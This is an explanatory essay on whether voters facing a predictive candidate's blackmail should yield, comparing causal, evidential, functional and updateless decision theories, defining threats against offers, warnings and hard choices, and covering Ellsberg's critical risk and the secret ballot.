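# Blackmail in Elections and Whether a Predicted Voter Should Refuse to Yield

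## The election-blackmail case and the decision theories it tests

Electoral blackmail is an attempt to win an election by threatening harm if voters choose someone else. A blackmailer usually does not want to carry out his threat. He makes it because he expects it to work, and he would not make it if he expected voters to ignore it. Voters' willingness to yield therefore affects whether anyone threatens them. Decision theorists, who study how agents should choose, disagree about how this fact should influence voters once they have been threatened.

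### The standard case

A candidate, the *threatener*, is about to lose an election. Before the vote, he can announce that he will cause a catastrophe, such as an armed uprising, unless he wins. He is good at predicting how the voters would respond, and he makes the threat only if he expects enough of them to *yield*, meaning vote as he demands. If he expects them to *refuse*, meaning vote as they would have without the threat, he says nothing and his rival wins peacefully. For now, the voters who oppose him count as a single agent, although in a real election millions of people decide separately.

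The payoffs below include everything that either side cares about, pride and indignation among them.

| What happens | Voters | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| He makes no threat and the rival wins | 0 | 0 |
| He makes the threat, the voters yield and he wins | −10 | +5 |
| He makes the threat, the voters refuse and he causes the catastrophe | −1,000 | −20 |

The threatener's payoffs explain why he makes the threat only when he is confident that the voters will yield. If he thinks they will yield with probability q, his expected payoff is 5q − 20(1 − q) from making the threat and 0 from staying silent. Making the threat is therefore better for him only when q is above 0.8.

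A candidate who has already lost gains nothing by giving up 20 to carry out his threat, so voters might reasonably doubt that he would. The standard case removes this doubt by stipulating that the catastrophe follows if he has made the threat and the voters refuse.

Suppose the blackmailer has made his threat. The voters lose 10 if they yield and 1,000 if they refuse, so yielding seems clearly better. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this point about a blackmail victim who can escape ruin by paying $1: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

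But the voters are in this position only because the threatener predicted that they would yield. Had he predicted that they would refuse, he would have made no threat and they would have lost nothing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applies the same reasoning to a similar blackmailer and concludes that anyone building an agent to face him should build one that refuses.

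Both sides do the arithmetic correctly but disagree about which comparison a rational voter should make. The main decision theories disagree on the same question.

### Four theories and a predictor

In this literature, a *predictor* is someone, such as the threatener, who forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. The best-known predictor appears in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and a closed box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time put the million in B if and only if he forecast that she would take only B. He has since left, and the contents of B will not change.

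An agent who follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed what has already happened. If B is full with probability p, taking B alone is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So she takes both, and the predictor, who foresaw this, has nearly always left B empty. In the election, the threat has likewise already been made when the voters choose. Voters who follow CDT compare a loss of 10 from yielding with a loss of 1,000 from refusing, so they yield. Soares and Fallenstein think CDT is mistaken but describe it as the modern academic standard.

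*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) puts evidence in the place of effects: the agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things are. If she learns that she has taken B alone, she can be 99 per cent confident that it is full, which gives that act an expected value of $990,000. Taking both comes to 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. She takes B alone. The usual complaint against EDT is that it makes no distinction between kinds of correlation. Imagine a lesion that causes both a fondness for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading an EDT agent gives up smoking, because smoking would be bad news, although giving it up does nothing for her health. (Defenders of EDT have replies to this, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think the example badly confused.)

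EDT agents take only box B in Newcomb's problem, but they yield to blackmail. In Newcomb's problem the box is still closed when the agent chooses, so her choice is evidence about its contents. Voters who have heard the threat already know what the threatener predicted, because he makes the threat only if he expects them to yield. They therefore expect to lose 10 if they yield and 1,000 if they refuse.

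Yudkowsky and Soares proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT) to improve on both. An FDT agent regards her decision as the output of a procedure and asks which output would be best, given everything that depends on that procedure. Their example is two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but it would be foolish to imagine one showing a different sum while the other still shows 7336. An accurate forecast is tied to the agent's choice in much the same way, because the predictor has in effect worked through her procedure in advance. The FDT agent therefore takes only box B. She also smokes, because whether she has the lesion does not depend on her procedure.

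Voters who follow FDT consider what would happen if their decision procedure answered threats like this one with "refuse". The threatener would very probably have predicted the refusal and made no threat. That looks better than losing 10, so they refuse, even after hearing the threat.

This reasoning requires the agent to suppose that a fixed function has a different output from its actual one, which is as impossible as the sum having a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfying account of how to do this, and they call a closely related gap perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. The gap also troubled Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal that eventually rejected it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later set out FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

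The older *updateless decision theory* (UDT), from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), treats the agent as a program that receives an input and returns an output. The program weighs the consequences of each output everywhere it is run or predicted, without first updating its beliefs on the input. In Dai's example, Counterfactual Mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he pays her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid on heads. An agent who has seen heads gains nothing by paying. But judged from before the toss, with an accurate predictor, an agent who pays on heads loses $100 half the time and gains $10,000 the other half, an average gain of $4,950, so the UDT agent pays.

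In the general form described in LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a UDT agent picks the policy that looks best by the beliefs she held before observing anything, and then follows it. Voters who do this refuse to yield, since refusal looked better before the threat was made. Yudkowsky calls the family that includes FDT and UDT *logical decision theory* (LDT). The entry *Logical decision theories* on the reference site Arbital summarizes the shared rule as "Decide as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm."

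To write the definitions in symbols, let V be the value of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, and E an expected value. The first three lines follow Yudkowsky and Soares in simplified notation. The operator *do* sets a variable directly and changes only what depends on it.

- EDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | act = a, observation = x).
- CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | *do*(act = a), observation = x).
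- FDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | *do*(output of this procedure on x = a)).
- UDT: choose the policy π with the highest E(V | policy = π), then do what π prescribes for x.

EDT and CDT agents treat the observation x as a fact about the world and consider only the worlds in which it holds. FDT and UDT agents use x only to identify which part of their own procedure they are running, and they still count the worlds in which they would have observed something else.

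### Judging an act and judging a policy

A *policy* is a rule that fixes in advance what an agent does in each situation she may observe. In the standard case, only the policies of yielding to a threat and refusing one matter, because without a threat the rival wins either way. The next table compares the value of each act once the threat has been made with the value of the corresponding policy against a threatener who always predicts correctly.

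| | As an act, after the threat | As a policy, before any threat |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | −10 | −10 |
| Refuse | −1,000 | 0 |

Yielding has a payoff of −10 in both calculations. They differ only in whether a voter who has just heard the threat should assign −1,000 or 0 to refusing.

Before the threatener makes his forecast, voters who follow CDT would bind themselves to refuse, and would pay for the means to do so, because binding themselves would cause him to stay silent. Once he has made the threat, they yield. LessWrong calls this pattern dynamic inconsistency and presents UDT as a cure for it. Soares and Fallenstein add that someone who chooses policies can always imitate someone who chooses act by act, since "do whatever looks best given what I have seen" is itself a policy, but that the reverse is not true.

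The argument is sound if policies should be evaluated before any threat is made. A defender of CDT can reject that condition, because the voters are choosing after the threat. Schwarz points out that among people who already face a blackmailer, those who follow CDT fare dramatically better than those who follow FDT. The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* tries to make the updateless answer easier to accept by describing it as cooperation with one's past self. The agent then refuses out of something like loyalty to a plan, and no longer has to claim that refusing is the best act at the moment of choice.

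A small example on the LessWrong page shows another reason why policies matter. Somebody tosses a coin, shows an agent the result and asks her to choose $10 or $20. She gets the money only if she would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If she works out her choice for each result separately, she may choose $10, because that is the best choice if she expects that she would have chosen $10 on the other result. If she makes both choices together, she takes $20. Dai's first version of UDT had this fault, and a later version removed it by choosing whole policies. Yudkowsky and Soares also write their equations for single acts, but they prefer a version that selects policies, and they think the difference matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents. An election has many agents, but as long as the voters are treated as one, both versions lead to refusal.

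A threatener can reason the same way about his own threats. LessWrong also gives the example of Alice, who warns Bob that she will beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, following through only leaves her worse off, but a policy of following through may well be worthwhile if it keeps him from stealing.

### Where the case comes from

No single text seems to have introduced the case, but Yudkowsky and Soares discuss both of its parts in one paper, where they claim in a single sentence that FDT agents resist extortion and form successful voting coalitions. Their extortion example is a dilemma they call mechanical blackmail, in which the blackmailer, like the threatener in the election case, acts only on a prediction that the victim will pay. In their voting example, ten people can each spend $1,000 to reach a polling booth, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If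 everybody knows that everybody follows CDT, none of them votes unless they were convinced at the outset that the rest would. FDT agents all vote, because each expects the others to reason as she does.

Elections were already a stock example for these theories. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* uses a contest that ends 8,003 to 8,000, in which no single vote changed the outcome, and Yudkowsky, in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, lists whether to vote among the practical questions on which decision theories differ. The FDT paper does not combine the two claims. Voters under threat need both, because they have to refuse to yield through many separate votes, cast by people who may or may not be *correlated voters* (people who reason alike).

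In 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* whether Muslim voters in Michigan who were angry at the Biden administration's support for Israel had good reason to vote for Donald Trump to punish Kamala Harris. He put the question to Yudkowsky, who replied that a sensible analysis needs LDT and that such votes look like a threat. This reverses the roles in the standard case, since the voters made the threat and the candidate had to decide whether to give in. Yudkowsky also warned that he was relying on results nobody has yet proved.

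### The question in its exact form

The threatener must be a very good but fallible predictor. If the predictions were perfect, voters who would refuse would never hear the threat, and the problem would have little point. Schwarz stipulates the same for his blackmailer, and adds that the victim is certain never to meet a similar situation again, so refusing cannot serve as a warning to anyone else. Both conditions carry over to the voters. He also correctly observes that a proud CDT agent, who would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit, will refuse without following FDT. But such an agent has different payoffs. In the standard case the payoffs already include the voters' pride, and the catastrophe is still a hundred times worse than the threatener's victory.

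Under these conditions, refusal makes the catastrophe more likely both as an act and as a policy. Refusing after the threat has been made raises the probability from zero to one, while a policy of refusing raises it from zero to the chance that the threatener mistakes refusers for yielders. Voters who always yield never suffer the catastrophe, but they nearly always elect the threatener. A policy of refusal adds some risk of catastrophe, but it means he seldom makes the threat. Is it rational for voters who have heard the threat to refuse, when they know that refusing makes the catastrophe more likely?

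## What counts as blackmail in an election

In the standard case, the threatener announces the catastrophe only to make the voters yield. Real campaigns are harder to classify. Politicians routinely tell voters that something bad will happen if they choose wrongly, and the argument for refusal applies to only some of these statements. A voter who disregards every unpleasant consequence will ignore threats, but she will also ignore sound reasons to vote against a bad candidate.

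Decision theorists use "blackmail" loosely to mean getting something from people by threatening to harm them, which lawyers would call extortion. The legal meaning of "blackmail" is too narrow to use here. Its central case is a demand for money in return for keeping a secret, and lawyers have long argued about why this should be a crime. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) illustrates the puzzle with a celebrity who has an illegitimate child. Someone who knows about the child is allowed to publish the fact or keep quiet, yet most people think he commits a crime if he asks her to pay for his silence.

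### Threats, offers, warnings and hard choices

Someone who makes a *threat* says he will make another person worse off unless she does what he wants, while someone who makes an *offer* says he will make her better off if she does. "Worse" and "better" need a point of comparison, which philosophers call the *baseline*. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* traces this approach to Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion, published the same year as his paper on Newcomb's problem. Most philosophers who have written about coercion since then compare the victim's situation before and after the demand.

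Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a child is drowning and a passer-by says he will pull her out for $1,000. He is offering a rescue if the baseline is that he walks on, but threatening to let her drown if the baseline is what he ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* reports that Alan Wertheimer, who wrote a leading book on the subject, thought several baselines useful and chose between them according to what was at issue. It also mentions a theorist who accepts the odd result that Smith is coercing Jones if Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith proposes to change his habits for a fee.

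For voters whose choices someone else predicts, the most useful baseline for telling a threat from an offer is what each party would do if it could not influence the other's behaviour. Smith would watch television even if Jones could not pay him to stop, so he is making an offer. The threatener in the standard case would keep quiet and lose peacefully if nothing he said could change a vote, so he is making a threat. This baseline requires no prior view about anybody's rights. It also identifies the harms that people attract by being ready to yield, which are the harms a policy of refusal can prevent.

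A *warning* is a report of harm that will come from somewhere else, or that the speaker would cause in any case. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* analyses a threat as two speech acts, in which the speaker commits himself to do something and directs the hearer to act. It puts warnings in a different class. "If you elect my rival, the currency will collapse" is a warning. It may be mistaken or a lie, but a policy of ignoring such statements does not protect the currency. The philosopher Scott Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that even a credible bluff is likely to be worse than a deliberately false warning about some other danger, and wrong in a different way. Threats can also be made without words. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* gives the example of a state that moves troops to a border, and a candidate can threaten voters in the same way by keeping a private army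 outside the capital.

In a *hard choice*, every option is bad but nobody arranged the options to get a response. Readers discussing *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* use the example of a boulder rolling towards a car. The driver should swerve, because a policy of never swerving would not have stopped the boulder from rolling. But if somebody pushed the boulder because he expected drivers to swerve, he has made a threat, and a reputation for never swerving might have stopped him. The same discussion includes a bank that will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage. The bank repossesses to get its money back, so an owner who treats its letters as blackmail and refuses to pay will lose the house.

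### Nesov's doubt

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on LessWrong, questioned whether blackmail is a decision-theoretic category. In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, he begins with a natural definition, in which a blackmailer leaves his victim with two options that are both worse for her than the default, one of which is better for him. If the default is worse for her than either option, the interaction is a trade.

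He questions why the victim should compare her options with the default rather than some other outcome, since the blackmailer has already acted by the time she chooses and the default can no longer happen. If she ignores the default and considers only the payoffs she now faces, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good, and a man who decides not to blow up her car looks the same as one who gives her a car. Nesov hypothesized that "blackmail" is the feeling people have when their minds recommend against cooperating for reasons they can't inspect. On this view, the advice never to give in to blackmail contains little information, because people use the word only after some part of them has already decided not to give in.

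One reply proposed a three-part definition. A person faces blackmail if someone else has made her worse off than the default, she must now choose between an option that is worse for him and one that is better for him, and in the short term she would prefer the one that is better for him. The standard case meets all three conditions. The threat removes the peaceful outcome, which is worth 0. The voters can then leave the threatener 20 worse off or 5 better off, and they lose far less by leaving him better off.

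This definition still relies on a default, so it does not answer Nesov by itself. Another participant in the discussion gave a better answer, which is that being left alone matters more than the other things that failed to happen because a different policy could have brought it about. The blackmailer chose whether to threaten his victim based on what he expected of her, but no policy of hers would have made a benevolent stranger appear with $1,000. This answer should satisfy anyone who chooses policies. A follower of CDT has much less use for the category of blackmail once someone has threatened her, because she holds the past fixed.

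A third suggestion was to define the default as what the other person would do if he believed his target could not respond to incentives. This is close to the baseline adopted above, but its proposer noticed a difficulty. A man who enjoys blowing up cars would do so anyway, so his demand for money to stop counts as an offer, which would give extortionists a reason to become sadists. A man who became a sadist to collect the money is still making a threat, but his victim needs to know something about his past to recognize it.

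### The Baron and the Countess

The comic story *Countess and Baron attempt to define blackmail, fail* starts with a clear example. Baron Chastity has love letters that would embarrass both him and the Countess of Rectitude. He orders an assistant to publish them unless she gives him a priceless vase. Publication would hurt the Baron too, so the order makes sense only as a way to influence the Countess, and she would much rather he couldn't give the order. These two features seem to define blackmail well.

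The story then applies the two features to less sinister behaviour. The Countess acquires the left one of a pair of winged sandals, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The Baron remembers a shop that stocks the right sandal and hurries to buy it so he can sell it to her at an inflated price. He has no use for it and would not buy it if she could not pay. She would rather he stayed at home, because she would then buy it from the shop. He has both features of a blackmailer, although most people would call him a middleman. He also has both when he discovers he already owns the sandal and cancels an order to give it to charity, or when he hires the god Hephaestus to make a new one, leaving Hephaestus too busy to make one for her.

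The middleman and the man with the letters differ in what they do if the Countess refuses. If she won't buy the sandal, the Baron doesn't have to do anything, and he would probably accept a lower price. But if she won't give up the vase, he has to hurt himself to carry out his threat against her. He therefore relies on her giving in. In *The Blackmail Equation*, an earlier story about the couple that presents a model by Yudkowsky, the blackmailer never reveals the affair, because the Countess generally pays.

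However, a threat is not always clearly blackmail just because carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. By the end of the story, the Baron has spent 19.98 silver pieces on the sandal and publicly vows to accept no less than 20. He would still make a profit at 19.99, so the vow makes sense only if it pushes up the price, and keeping it could lose him a sale. This is haggling, and it has the structure of blackmail on a small scale. A definition that uses only payoffs and motives probably can't separate haggling from blackmail cleanly.

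### The rock test

Yudkowsky offered two tests when defending his view of the Michigan voters. One is whether anybody would do the same thing to a rock, which cannot respond. The other is whether the target would rather the interaction had never occurred. These tests are close to the two features of the Baron's letters, so the middleman also counts as a blackmailer under them. But they work well on most other cases when used together.

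The rock test alone cannot distinguish a threat from an offer, because nobody offers to trade with a rock either. The difference is that a customer is glad the trader came and will go to some trouble to complete the deal, while the victim of a threat would go to some trouble to keep the threatener away. If someone would do the harmful thing even to a rock, his target faces a hard choice rather than a threat, and anyone who tells her about it is giving a warning.

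Two acts can cost the target the same amount on average and still differ in this respect. Yudkowsky imagines negotiating over an artwork with a woman who would gain $1 million from the deal and values her own life at $1 billion. A 10 per cent chance of being refused the deal costs her $100,000 on average, and so does a 0.01 per cent chance of being shot. She has reason to seek out a negotiator who sometimes refuses, since she may still profit from meeting him, but no reason to seek out the gunman.

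*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock would, except against opponents who will accept a loss to punish a particular way of making decisions. His example adds a third move, Nuke, to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If either player chooses it, both get −100. He doesn't state the other payoffs, but *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which credits its example to him, uses the usual ones. Each cell below lists the Baron's payoff first and the Countess's second.

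| | Countess cooperates | Countess defects | Countess nukes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −100, −100 |
| Baron defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |
| Baron nukes | −100, −100 | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

Suppose the Baron can commit in advance to how he will respond to each of the Countess's moves, and she takes his rule as given. This sets aside whether she could commit to a rule first. Without the bomb, his best rule is to copy her. She then gets 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so both cooperate. With the bomb, he can commit to defecting if she cooperates and pressing Nuke otherwise. Cooperating then gives her 0 and any other move gives her −100, so she cooperates and he gets 5.

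If a rock that always defects took the Countess's place, the Baron would not make his threat, because he would lose 100 by making it and can get 1 by defecting. The rock would also get 1, which is more than the Countess got by responding sensibly to the threat. She would do best if she accepted a proposal of mutual cooperation, which is worth 3 to her, but ignored the bomb threat as a rock would.

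The Countess can deter the Baron without being perfectly unresponsive to threats. If he thinks she will yield with probability q, his threat is worth 5q − 100(1 − q) to him. This exceeds the 3 he could get from mutual cooperation only if q is above about 0.98, compared with 0.8 for the threatener in the standard case. *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma* sets the payoff from Nuke at minus infinity, which makes the example less realistic because the slightest doubt that the Countess will yield would then deter him.

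*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (May 2025) also raises an objection. A threatener might bomb an occasional rock on purpose so that his other victims go on believing that surrender is their best option. Because he would bomb a rock, the test wrongly classes his demand as a hard choice. One can repair the test by supposing that all of his potential victims are rocks, since he would then have nobody to impress and no reason to bomb them. But the repair does not help whichever victim becomes a rock first, because he may bomb that victim as an example to the others.

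### When the baseline is in dispute

A reader of the Michigan post raised a different problem. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything, so a player who turns down $1 gives up a dollar to deprive the proposer of $9. The reader asked why that is a defence of fairness when pressing Nuke is a threat.

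The reader's point was that this can't be answered from the payoffs. The same payoffs could describe two partners who have done equal work and must agree on how to share the proceeds, or an honest trader with a cartload of silk and a robber who will burn it unless he gets a cut. Either way, the parties divide $10 or end up with nothing, but an even split seems fair to the partners and outrageous to the trader.

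If the parties had never met, the partners would have had nothing to divide, whereas the trader would have kept all his silk. This baseline distinguishes the two stories, though the payoffs alone do not. But the reader added that the robber might be a medieval customs official. Perhaps the official's men keep bandits off the road, and the trader would have lost his silk without them. People who disagree about what would happen without the official will also disagree about whether the toll is extortion, and the rock test cannot settle the matter for them.

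In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Yudkowsky acknowledges that the concept of a threat is "not theoretically solid" and suggests working out first what would be fair, then defining threats relative to that. In the same reply, he compares the voters' conduct with what both sides would do if they "had never heard of each other". These two baselines give the same result for the man with the bomb, but they can give different results for a political party that takes its supporters for granted.

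### Five electoral cases

The table applies both tests to five kinds of electoral pressure. The first four target voters, and the last targets a candidate.

| Case | Would it happen if the target could not respond? | Would the target rather it had never happened? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate will fight if he loses | Only if he prefers war to defeat | Yes | Blackmail, unless he would fight anyway |
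| A candidate will punish non-supporters if he wins | Only if he would persecute them anyway | Yes | Blackmail, unless he would do it anyway |
| A party offers a captive group little | Yes | No | Not blackmail, unless the baseline is a fair share |
| A party funds its rival's most extreme contender | No | Yes, for most voters | Turns on the baseline |
| A bloc says it will vote for the worse candidate | No | Yes | Blackmail |

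The candidate who will fight if he loses resembles the threatener in the standard case. But if war were worth +1 to him instead of −20, he would fight after any defeat, however the voters were disposed to respond, and his announcement would be a warning. The voters would face something like the boulder, losing 10 if they elected him and 1,000 if they didn't. A policy of refusal would no longer bring them peace, so FDT and UDT would recommend electing him, as CDT already does. Liberians who feared in 1997 that the warlord Charles Taylor would return to war if he lost could not easily tell which kind of candidate he was.

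An armed candidate also has a reason to make sure he would fight if he lost. He might recruit soldiers who expect to live by looting, so that he could not restrain them after a defeat. If he did this because he expected frightened voters to give in, a known policy of refusal might have deterred him from recruiting them, so the voters face a threat after all.

In Scienceline's *We might have just elected a nightmare AI thought experiment* (2017), Dan Robitzski compared Donald Trump's 2016 campaign with Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong about a future artificial intelligence that torments everyone who did not help to create it. He conceded that Trump may not have threatened ordinary people as directly as the basilisk does. Some of what Robitzski describes was not a threat in the sense used here. For example, the claim that only Trump could defeat the Islamic State group or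 save the economy was a warning, whether or not it was true. The comparison works better for a candidate who says he will punish the people who opposed him.

Such a candidate can carry out his threat only if he wins, so voters who refuse together defeat him and go unpunished, whereas in the standard case they suffer the catastrophe. But each voter knows the others may not refuse. According to Robitzski, people who believe in the basilisk reason that nobody suffers if everyone serves it, and that if some people refuse, it is better not to be one of them. Voters who could decide as a group would have little reason to yield. The secret ballot also helps them, because the winner can punish only visible acts such as donations and endorsements. Punishing people after he wins gains him no votes in that election. If he would persecute his opponents anyway, from hatred or to weaken them before the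 next election, voters should treat his words as information about what kind of president he would be.

A captive group will vote for a party whatever it does, because the party's rival is worse. A party that offers such a group little is not blackmailing it. The party would offer just as little if the group's votes could not change under any circumstances. The group also would not prefer that the party did not exist, since it would then be left with the rival. The party benefits from the rival's unpopularity with the group but did not cause it. Members of the group may reply that their votes help the party win, so they deserve a share of what the victory brings. If a fair share is the baseline, the low offer does harm them. Yudkowsky's two baselines give opposite answers here, and the dispute is about what the party owes its supporters.

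Parties sometimes make their rivals worse. In 2022, Democratic organizations paid for advertisements that drew attention to hard-line candidates in several Republican primaries, because they hoped to face weaker opponents in November. In one Michigan district, the Democrats' House campaign committee ran an advertisement that called John Gibbs too conservative, a description that would appeal to many Republican primary voters. Gibbs beat the incumbent, Peter Meijer, who had voted to impeach Trump, and then lost to the Democrat, Hillary Scholten.

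Suppose a voter who favours the party loses 0 if it wins, 10 if a moderate rival wins and 100 if an extreme one does. The party has a 50 per cent chance of beating the moderate and an 80 per cent chance of beating the extremist. If the party helps the extremist win the primary, its own chance of winning the election rises by 30 percentage points, but this voter's expected loss rises from 5 to 20. Voters who would have preferred the moderate do even worse.

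The party spends the money only because votes in November depend on whom it faces, and most voters would rather it had stayed out of the primary. The case also fits the three-part definition. Yet the party issues no demand and does nothing further to voters who reject it, like the Baron when he buys the sandal before the Countess can reach the shop. Once the primary is over, voters have an ordinary choice between a bad candidate and a worse one. But compared with the day before the primary, the party has taken away an option they liked better in order to get their votes. A known habit of voting against parties that do this would discourage it, at some risk of electing the extremist. It is reasonable to call this blackmail if one uses the earlier baseline, although the party still has no threat to carry out.

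A bloc that says it will vote for the candidate it considers worse is easier to classify. The Michigan voters Astral Codex Ten discusses understood that Trump supported Israel even more than Harris did. If Harris had been unable to respond to them, they would have had no reason, on that issue, to help him win, so their plan was a threat by Yudkowsky's baseline. A voter who prefers Trump for other reasons isn't threatening anyone by voting for him, although her ballot looks the same.

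Abstention is a less clear case. Yudkowsky's critics pointed out that a bloc that prefers Harris would vote for her if bargaining were impossible, so staying home to punish her also departs from the baseline. The only difference is that voting takes some effort, and people who would not have made that effort anyway are not threatening anyone by staying home.

An ordinary election between two bad candidates is not blackmail, although people sometimes call it that, because nobody created the worse alternative in order to win votes for the better one. The voters may face the same losses as in the standard case after they hear the threat, 10 under one candidate and 1,000 under the other. But both candidates would have stood on the same platforms even if these voters had been unable to respond, and no policy of refusal would have persuaded the worse one to withdraw. Voters who refuse to support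 the better candidate therefore make the worse one more likely to win and deter nobody.

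## When voters believe a candidate's threat

In the standard case, the voters know that the catastrophe will follow if they refuse, but real voters have to guess whether a candidate will carry out his threat. A candidate who talks of war before an election may only want to frighten people, and may not want to fight once he has lost. Whether voters should yield depends partly on how likely he is to do what he says.

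### Threats that would hurt the threatener

Suppose nothing guarantees *follow-through*, meaning that the threatener carries out the harm if voters refuse. Once he has lost, rebelling leaves him 20 worse off than going home, so he goes home if these payoffs are all he cares about. Voters who foresee this will ignore his threat, so he gains nothing by making it.

Game theorists call this outcome a *subgame perfect equilibrium*. Each player has a plan for the whole game, and that plan must be the best one available from every point the game could reach, including points nobody expects. The more familiar Nash equilibrium only requires each plan to be best against the other players' plans. A candidate's plan to rebel after any refusal can be part of a Nash equilibrium, because voters who expect him to rebel do best to yield, and if they yield, he never has to rebel. Subgame perfection excludes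 the plan because he would abandon it if the voters refused.

*Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists the conditions that make a situation extortion. One is that the extorter does worse by carrying out his threat than by dropping it. By the reasoning above, nobody should believe such a threat unless something forces the extorter to follow through.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture the economist Daniel Ellsberg first gave in March 1959, describes four ways a threatener can get round this difficulty. He can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he will lose if he backs down, make his victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational. He may also really be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. A candidate might bind himself by ordering his militia to march when it hears he has lost,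 and then making himself unreachable. He might put up a forfeit by telling his supporters so often that he will never concede that they would desert him if he did.

A candidate also doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* point out that a promise burdens its maker if it succeeds, while a threat burdens him if it fails. A candidate who wins by promising new schools has to build them, but one who wins by threatening an uprising doesn't have to start it. If he is confident of winning, he can therefore threaten far more harm than he has the means to inflict.

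### Critical risk

Voters can ask how likely a candidate must be to carry out a threat for yielding to be the better choice, and they do not have to decide whether the threat is credible or empty. Ellsberg called this probability the *critical risk*.

In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, the mathematician Bill Casselman explains the idea with a robbery that Ellsberg described in his lecture. A "little old lady" handed a New York bank teller a note saying that she had a glass of acid and two accomplices, and he gave her $3,420. Casselman assigns the teller a loss of 0 if he refuses and she does nothing, 20 if he pays, and 100 if he refuses and she carries out the threat. If the probability that she follows through is p, his average loss from refusing is 100p. This is more than 20 when p is above 20 per cent, so that is his critical risk.

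When calling a bluff causes no loss, the critical risk is the loss from yielding divided by the loss from follow-through. The table also includes an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, in which Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself and demands $1,000 not to.

| Victim | Loss from yielding | Loss from follow-through | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 20 | 100 | 20% |
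| Bob | $1,000 | $10,000 | 10% |
| Voters in the standard case | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

When the critical risk is 1 per cent, voters can safely rely on the argument from subgame perfection only if they are more than 99 per cent sure that it applies to this candidate. They would have to know his payoffs, that he acts on them, and that he has not bound himself to fight, and few voters could be that sure about an armed politician.

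It also means that a threat can work even if it is almost certainly a bluff. Suppose the threatener would rebel after only 2 per cent of refusals and would otherwise back down without losing anything. The voters then lose 20 on average by refusing, twice what they lose by yielding, while the threatener loses only 0.4 on average when they refuse. If he expects them to yield with probability q, making the threat is worth 5q − 0.4(1 − q) to him, which is positive when q is above about 0.07. With certain follow-through, q had to be above 0.8, so a threatener who will probably back down needs much less confidence that the voters will yield.

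Ellsberg (1960) also used critical risk to analyse nuclear deterrence in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. He defined the Soviet critical risk as the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. It equals what they gain by waiting if no attack comes, divided by the sum of that gain and what they lose by waiting if one does. For the voters, refusal gains 10 if the threat is a bluff and loses 990 if it is not, so the critical risk is again 10/(10 + 990), or 1 per cent.

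He wanted the United States to raise the Soviet critical risk, so that an ambiguous warning would be less likely to provoke a Soviet strike. One way was to make American forces harder to destroy in a first strike. A higher critical risk would also help voters under threat. If peacekeepers could contain an uprising so that it cost voters 100 instead of 1,000, their critical risk would rise from 1 to 10 per cent, and a candidate would have to be much more convincing to frighten them into yielding.

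All these calculations take the threat as given, as CDT does. They also assume that yielding prevents the harm, but it doesn't always.

### What the secret ballot protects

Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is a classic study of threats and bargaining, observed that the secret ballot protects voters by taking away their power to prove how they voted. If a thug tells a voter to support the mayor or be beaten, she can vote for someone else and tell him she obeyed. He knows he could not catch her lying, so he has less reason to threaten her.

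The protection works only if voters cannot give it up. If a voter could choose to take a receipt, the thug would demand to see it and would assume that a voter without one had disobeyed him. *Preventing Coercion in E-Voting* therefore separates three properties of a voting system. Under *privacy*, the system does not reveal how anyone voted. Under *receipt-freeness*, a voter gains no information that could prove her vote to a coercer. *Coercion-resistance* is stronger still. It requires that a voter can always vote as she intends while appearing to do everything the coercer asks, even if he is in contact with her before, during and after the vote.

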